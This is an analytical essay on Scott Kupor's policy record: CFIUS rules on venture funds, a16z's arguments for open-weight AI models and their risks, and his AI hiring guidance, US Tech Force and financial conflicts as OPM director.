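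Congress passed the act in August 2018 and gave Kupor most of what he wanted for funds. A foreign limited partner's stake does not trigger the new reviews if a non-foreign general partner runs the fund and the limited partner cannot control the fund's decisions or see the startups' private technical information. CFIUS can review a direct minority stake in a critical technology company when the foreign investor gets a board seat, access to such information or a say in decisions about the technology. The law does not include the exemption Kupor requested for very small stakes, so an investor with 5 percent and a board seat can still face review. This seems a sensible compromise, because an investor's access to information matters more to security than the size of its stake.

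Kupor had warned the Senate Banking Committee that if investing became more burdensome, "we will continue to see a steady decline in our global share." By his figures, the US share was 90 percent twenty years earlier, 81 percent ten years earlier and 53 percent in 2017. Most of that fall came before CFIUS had any power over small venture stakes, so CFIUS can hardly have caused it. In a January 2025 post, Kupor put the US share at 57 percent in 2024, up from 48 percent. The steady decline had not happened, but this only weakly tests his forecast because Congress had removed much of the burden he warned about.

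The post suggested that investors were putting less money into China and that the United States was strong in AI. A fall in Chinese investment can raise the American share of worldwide investment even if American startups receive no more money. Suppose they receive $48 of every $100 invested. If their funding stays the same and funding everywhere else drops by 30 percent, their share rises to 57 percent.

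### a16z's case for open-weight models

Kupor warned that restrictions would send capital abroad. a16z similarly argues that if American law discourages open-weight models, the world will build on Chinese ones. The full argument comes from the firm, and Kupor himself has said little publicly on the subject. In early 2025 he posted quotations from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who regretted his company's open-source strategy.

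In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) emphasize the low price of open models, citing research that estimates switching from closed models to open ones in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70 percent and saved customers $25 billion. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reports that Lindy, a US startup, made such a switch by moving all its traffic to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4. Lindy's chief, Flo Crivello, said the model was ten times cheaper and had saved the company millions of dollars. Savings across the whole market are harder to estimate because some customers need the better performance of a closed model.

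Ramaswamy and Perault also value outside scrutiny. Anyone can read open-source software and look for flaws, and the two expect open AI to bring similar benefits. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program, but researchers can still test an open model without its developer's permission, study its internal workings and repeat one another's experiments.

Their warning about China rests partly on a claim that 80 percent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. The number appears to come from their colleague Martin Casado, whom The Economist quoted on the startups he deals with as an investor. Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* reprints his words: "I'd say 80% chance [they are] using a Chinese open-source model." Casado was guessing about the companies he sees, but the claim covers developers in general. Gradient Flow's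 *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models* applies the figure to all new AI startups. If a quarter of startups used open models and 80 percent of those chose Chinese ones, 20 percent of all startups would be building on Chinese models.

Better measurements show China leading in open models, but with shares far below 80 percent. Quartz reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of a recent year's downloads on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An earlier count, for the year to August 2025, put Chinese developers at 17.1 percent and American developers at 15.8 percent, though the two counts may use different methods. A study by a16z and OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, found that Chinese open models handled nearly 30 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in some weeks and about 13 percent on average. Ramaswamy and Perault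 describe the 30 percent as a share of "all AI usage," but it covers only OpenRouter's traffic.

The arguments about cost and China can also conflict, because the cheap models that startups want are often Chinese. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that a group of American startups urged the White House not to restrict the models. a16z signed NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which opposed "premature restrictions" without mentioning China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter*. A ban might help American developers of open models by removing their cheapest competitors, but it would raise costs for many of the startups that venture firms fund.

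Most people in this debate have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia gains from every model that needs its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue by selling access to closed models. OpenAI still signed a later version of the letter. Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have worried about the government deciding which models companies can offer.

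### Misuse and the loss of control

A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. A developer loses these controls once people have downloaded a model's weights. Users can also remove the model's safeguards with further training, which costs far less than building a model from scratch. a16z's principle of punishing misuse is harder to apply to open-weight models, because the police must first find the attacker, and someone who runs a model on their own computer leaves no record with its developer.

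Ramaswamy and Perault reply that the relevant risk is the added risk of open models over closed ones. They cite a 2024 federal review that took this approach and recommended monitoring open models without restricting them. This is the right comparison, but the review covered much weaker models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also opposes a ban, though he wants stronger safety testing for both open and closed models. Forlini reports that he rejected the open letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

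Defenders can use the time between a closed model's release and the arrival of a comparable open one to find and fix flaws. In May 2026 Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later Kimi K3 rivaled leading American models on key benchmarks. General benchmarks do not directly measure hacking ability, but defenders may have less time than Amodei thought.

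The delay may help less against biological weapons, because a software company can often fix a flaw in days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months. Ramaswamy and Perault note that Amodei told the Senate people could adapt open models for biological attacks, and that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton compared releasing large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain.

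An American ban would leave much of this danger in place because it could not remove the copies people already have, and anyone willing to break the law could still get new ones from abroad. According to Forlini, Amodei called a ban both ineffective and protectionist. The startups and researchers whom a16z wants to protect are the most likely to obey it.

### Why China leads

Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that a Chinese lab had the largest and most capable open model in almost every month of 2026. The most notable recent American challengers came from Meta and Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by former OpenAI staff, but they generally did not match the Chinese model Kimi K3 in size or popularity with developers. Tom's Hardware also lists the French company Mistral as a developer that publishes weights.

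a16z puts part of the blame on American regulation. Ramaswamy and Perault think that talk of licenses and bans after ChatGPT's release in 2022 "likely cast a shadow" over open development. The firm's podcast page *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026) is blunter and refers to "regulatory fear that killed American open-source development." Yet the proposals they complain about, SB 1047 among them, did not become law. By Ramaswamy and Perault's own account, the mood changed in 2024 and 2025, when the Biden administration declined to restrict open weights and the Trump administration endorsed them. China was still ahead in 2026. Fear of regulation could have had a delayed effect, since companies plan models well in advance, but a16z does not name a developer that kept a model closed for this reason.

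Company strategy explains more. The leading American labs sell access to closed models, so giving away their best models would undercut their business. Chinese companies often earn money in other ways. Alibaba's executives say its open models bring customers to its cloud service, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025). Gradient Flow adds that American open models have often been smaller and had restrictive licenses, and that in late 2025 developers were unsure whether Meta, once the main American supplier, would keep releasing them. Altman's regret, which Kupor quoted, also fits this explanation because it concerned a strategy OpenAI had chosen.

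Fortune (2026) reports that the presidential adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distillation, meaning that it trained the model on the outputs of an American one. According to Chan's *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, American AI companies want Washington to regulate the practice. Distillation would not explain why Chinese developers give their models away, even if it explains why the models are good.

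Moonshot's shortage of computing power is a more likely reason. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its machines. With open weights, other companies can run the model on their own machines. American policy may have contributed to this, though not in the way a16z describes. US export controls limit the advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, and a lab short of chips has more reason to let others run its models.

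## Kupor's use of AI at the Office of Personnel Management

Kupor's office gives him authority over federal employment, but not over how companies build or sell AI models. OPM sets policy on how the government hires, pays and manages its roughly two million civilian employees. It also runs the job site USAJOBS and the federal health and retirement programs, according to The Business of Government's *Insights from my conversation with Scott Kupor* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the president's staff, sets the rules for the government's own use of AI. But OPM advises agencies on how those rules apply to hiring, so Kupor has had to decide how much checking an AI tool needs when its mistakes can deprive someone of a job.

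### Small gains and "measured risk"

In July 2025, his first month in the post, Kupor told the Semafor reporter Talcott (2025), in *Q&A*, that federal employees try to avoid every possible failure. He wanted them to take "measured risk" with AI instead. He did not expect the rare, enormous wins that pay for a venture fund's failures. He told Mathews (2025), in *He left Andreessen Horowitz to help Trump downsize the government*, "This is not venture capital," and said he would gladly take a 5 or 10 percent gain in efficiency. But if a success brings a gain of only 10 percent, one serious failure can cancel many successes, so an agency has more reason than a fund to check a tool before using it.

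Kupor's early AI projects carried little risk. OPM gave its staff ChatGPT, and Kupor thought it was enough to remind them that such tools make things up and that a person must verify the output. Staff were reading public comments on proposed rules by hand, and he hoped to use AI to sort the comments. He had seen an 80-page reply to a single comment. In May 2026, *Hiring is hard* (Kupor, 2026) announced USA Class, an AI tool for writing federal job descriptions.

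OPM released a test version of a chatbot called FWD Chat that October to answer questions about the federal workforce. *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (Alder, 2026) explains that an OpenAI model turns each question into a database query and runs it on OPM's records. Users can read the query, so anyone who knows the query language can check whether it matches the question. This is a good safeguard against invented answers, but it cannot help when the answer is missing. Bernhard Kluger, an OPM official under President Obama, complained that the chatbot could not provide the number of probationary employees the government had dismissed in 2025. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, said that unanswered questions would show the agency what to improve next.

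Kupor has also tried to reassure staff who fear that AI will take their jobs. In *This time is different*, Kupor (2026) warned readers that his career in technology had biased him, then argued that earlier technological revolutions had created more jobs than they destroyed. He gave the example of cash machines, which reduced the number of tellers each bank branch needed. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers overall. The example is less comforting for federal workers because banks open branches to make money, while an agency that saves labor can expand its services only if Congress lets it keep the budget.

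### The US Tech Force

In December 2025 OPM launched the US Tech Force, which aimed to place about 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for two years each, mainly to speed up the adoption of AI. Most would be early in their careers, though managers from private companies could also join. About 25 companies agreed to provide training and mentors, and to consider the program's graduates for jobs. They can also nominate their own employees for the program. Kupor told reporters at the launch that the companies had made no firm agreement to hire anyone, according to FedScoop. The partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Kupor has criticized advantages for incumbents, but the program gives some of the largest incumbents an early look at recruits.

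Hiring was slow, with only 10 recruits having started work by May 2026 and about 60 by June. Alder (2026) reports in *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* that by November 17 Kupor counted "just about 500 engineers," half the goal. There was no shortage of applicants. In early June, Kupor (2026) told agencies in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* that 1,829 qualified technology candidates, from Tech Force and other programs, were available to hire immediately. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, blamed slow onboarding. OPM replied that agencies were "hungry for this talent" and that the program would reach its goal.

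On July 30, in *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans*, Kupor (2026) then asked agencies to reserve jobs and money for technology staff, including AI specialists, in the 2027 fiscal year and to list the posts they would fill through Tech Force. Tech Force tests applicants once and shares the list of those who qualify with many agencies. Kupor set a target for at least 60 percent of new outside hires in the competitive civil service to come from such shared lists. Reserving money should help, since managers cannot hire without a funded vacancy, but the money has to come from existing budgets. LawAI's *US Tech Force* suggested that Congress could provide money specifically for these posts.

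The recruiting followed large staff cuts. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*, reports that 386,826 people left the federal workforce in 2025 and about 122,000 joined. OPM expected to lose a third of its own staff that year, and Kupor told Mathews that his team was checking whether "we cut too deep" or had lost special skills. He told Rogelberg that cutting and hiring at the same time was a way to fill gaps in the workforce. Jacqueline Simon, policy director of a federal employees' union, objected in the Miami Herald that the government was not planning to hire in the areas it had "decimated." Kupor could accept that description, since he wanted a different mix of skills, but they disagree about whether the government still needed the people who left. The totals do not count technologists separately, so they cannot show whether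 500 recruits make up for the technical expertise that agencies lost.

### The investments he kept

To take the job, Kupor resigned as managing partner of a16z and agreed to sell his shares in Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and other companies. According to Mathews (2025), in *Trump appointee Scott Kupor resigns from some a16z funds, boards*, he also gave up his managing role in 32 of the firm's funds and any unvested carried interest. He remained a passive investor in 38 other funds, so he still gains when their companies do well.

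Kupor told Mathews in September 2025 that he saw no conflict, because his post gave him no influence over the policies that interest a16z. That is largely true of AI regulation, though he publicly supported the order against state AI laws while in office. It is less true of Tech Force, which works directly with technology companies, including a16z-funded ones such as Databricks and Coinbase.

The sharpest criticism concerns Kupor's own shares in Robinhood, a brokerage he named as a Tech Force partner in a December 2025 interview. NOTUS's *OPM Director Scott Kupor Publicly Touted Robinhood. He’s Also an Investor* (2026) revealed that he sold between $1.7 million and $3.5 million of its stock in June 2026. OPM replied that Kupor had agreed to every sale the government's ethics office proposed before his confirmation hearing, and that the office had not proposed selling Robinhood because OPM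 had no financial relationship with the company. But the hearing took place in April 2025, eight months before Tech Force began, so the review could hardly have considered the partnership.

The watchdog group CREW's *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor’s financial conflicts of interest* (2026) asked OPM's inspector general in August to investigate. Federal law bars officials from taking a substantial part in a particular matter in which they have a financial interest. Kupor probably did not break that law, since a recruiting partnership is unlikely to have much effect on Robinhood's share price. But ethics rules also cover the appearance of a conflict, and he could have avoided the question by selling the stock before the launch.

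Tech Force recruits may also have conflicts of interest, since companies can nominate employees who may later return to them. Kupor told Rogelberg that he would not dismiss the risk, but that OPM would keep former private-sector employees out of purchasing decisions. The rule is sensible but narrow, because an engineer can influence what an agency needs to buy without choosing the supplier.

### The hiring memo and "high-impact" AI

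Kupor's most important decision on AI concerns hiring. OMB's April 2025 policy places extra duties on agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to employment. The agency must test the system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it for harm and offer a remedy or appeal to the people it affects. An agency can ask its chief AI officer to waive some of these duties, but it must publish the waiver and the reason, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. The Biden administration used the same "principal basis" wording in 2024 to define "rights-impacting" AI, as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

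OMB presumes that using AI to screen job applicants is high-impact. An agency can rebut this presumption by documenting that the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, dated August 27, 2026, Kupor (2026) urged agencies to use AI throughout hiring and explained when he thought they could do this.

| Use of AI | Why it is usually not high-impact | What would change that |
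|---|---|---|
| Drafting job descriptions and interview questions | Officials review and revise the draft | They adopt it without a documented review |
| Screening and summarizing applications | An official examines the documents and decides from them | Officials merely approve the AI's output |
| Scoring or ranking candidates | An official can trace each score to the job criteria and the applicant's answers | Nobody can trace how the AI reached the score |
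| Checking a file before a job offer | The AI only points out missing papers or possible errors | Its output affects a candidate's rating or eligibility |
| Analyzing past hiring | The results do not decide anyone's application | The agency uses them in a decision about one person, which needs a new assessment |

Kupor reasons that if an official independently reviews the evidence, the justification for the decision comes from the official rather than the AI. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Starr gives the example of software that highlights the relevant lines of a résumé for an official who then considers the whole application. If officials instead sign off on the AI's recommendations without checking the record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

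Careful review takes time, and the memo is meant to save time. Suppose an agency receives 500 applications and an official needs ten minutes to read each one, or about 83 hours in total. If AI summaries cut the time to two minutes each, the official finishes in about 17 hours, but mostly by no longer reading the whole file. An official who still reads everything saves far less, though good highlighting would help. The uses that save the most time are therefore the most likely to fail Kupor's own test, and an agency under pressure to hire quickly has little reason to notice.

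Faster screening may not be the main way to speed up hiring. The Business of Government put the average federal hiring time at about 101 days in March, and Starr gives it as 87 days, against a target of 80. If the two averages are comparable, agencies had closed two-thirds of the gap before the memo appeared. Security checks and other steps after a job offer can take 30 to 90 days, and résumé software cannot shorten them.

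Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but worried that a tool could greatly influence a decision and still escape the stricter rules. Anex-Ries told Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, that the most striking example was the evaluation of individual applicants, and that many agencies already reasoned this way about AI. Starr, by contrast, said agencies had been "overly cautious" and treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Both could be right if personnel offices were more cautious than the rest of government.

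### Who checks the use

The memo partly fits a16z's principle of regulating use, since it puts no limits on how companies build AI. But a16z's approach relies mainly on punishing harm after it happens, while OMB's high-impact rules require checks beforehand. Kupor has told agencies when they can skip those checks. Punishment is a weak substitute for them because an applicant whom a tool wrongly screens out may never learn that AI was involved. Kupor partly addressed this problem by requiring records that auditors can examine and by preserving existing ways to challenge a rejection.

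OPM is also not neutral, because it is trying to speed up federal hiring, supplies hiring software with AI features, and charges agencies for help adopting AI. OMB's policy overrides the memo, and each agency makes its own determination. Still, an official who wants to avoid the stricter rules can now start from model wording that OPM has written for the purpose.

Bias in hiring has become easier to miss since OPM removed references to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures from its hiring regulations in 2026. The guidelines, which date from 1978, help employers detect hiring methods that exclude some groups much more than others. If 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women pass a test, for example, the result raises suspicion because the women's rate is less than four-fifths of the men's. OPM acted after the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines were unlawful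 because they encouraged employers to take race into account. Kupor said that hiring should depend on merit, and OPM kept its requirements that hiring methods relate to the job and not involve prohibited discrimination. But an AI tool can put a group at a disadvantage without anyone intending it, and comparing pass rates is the simplest way to find out. Kupor's memo does not require agencies to look for such patterns in past hiring, though it allows them to use AI to do so.

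In a January 2026 post, Kupor complained that a report on cancer-detecting AI did not compare the AI's errors with doctors' errors. The complaint is fair, because a tool that misses some tumors may still be an improvement if doctors miss more. Applying the same standard to hiring would mean giving identical applications to officials working alone and to officials using AI, then comparing their mistakes. If officials wrongly rejected 45 of 300 qualified applicants when working alone but only 30 with the tool, the tool would have helped. Kupor's memo calls for sampling to check that screening tools are accurate, but not for this comparison. Agencies could most naturally make the comparison during the testing that the high-impact rules require, but the memo often lets them avoid that testing.

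The comparison would be harder in hiring than in medicine. A biopsy can show whether the doctor or the machine was right, but an agency never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Several experts could grade a sample of applications without seeing the AI's output, which would give at least a reasonable benchmark. The test should also measure whether the tool keeps making the same mistake. Different officials make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one agency wrongly rejects may succeed at another. If agencies share a screening tool and a list of candidates, a single error could exclude an applicant from all of them.
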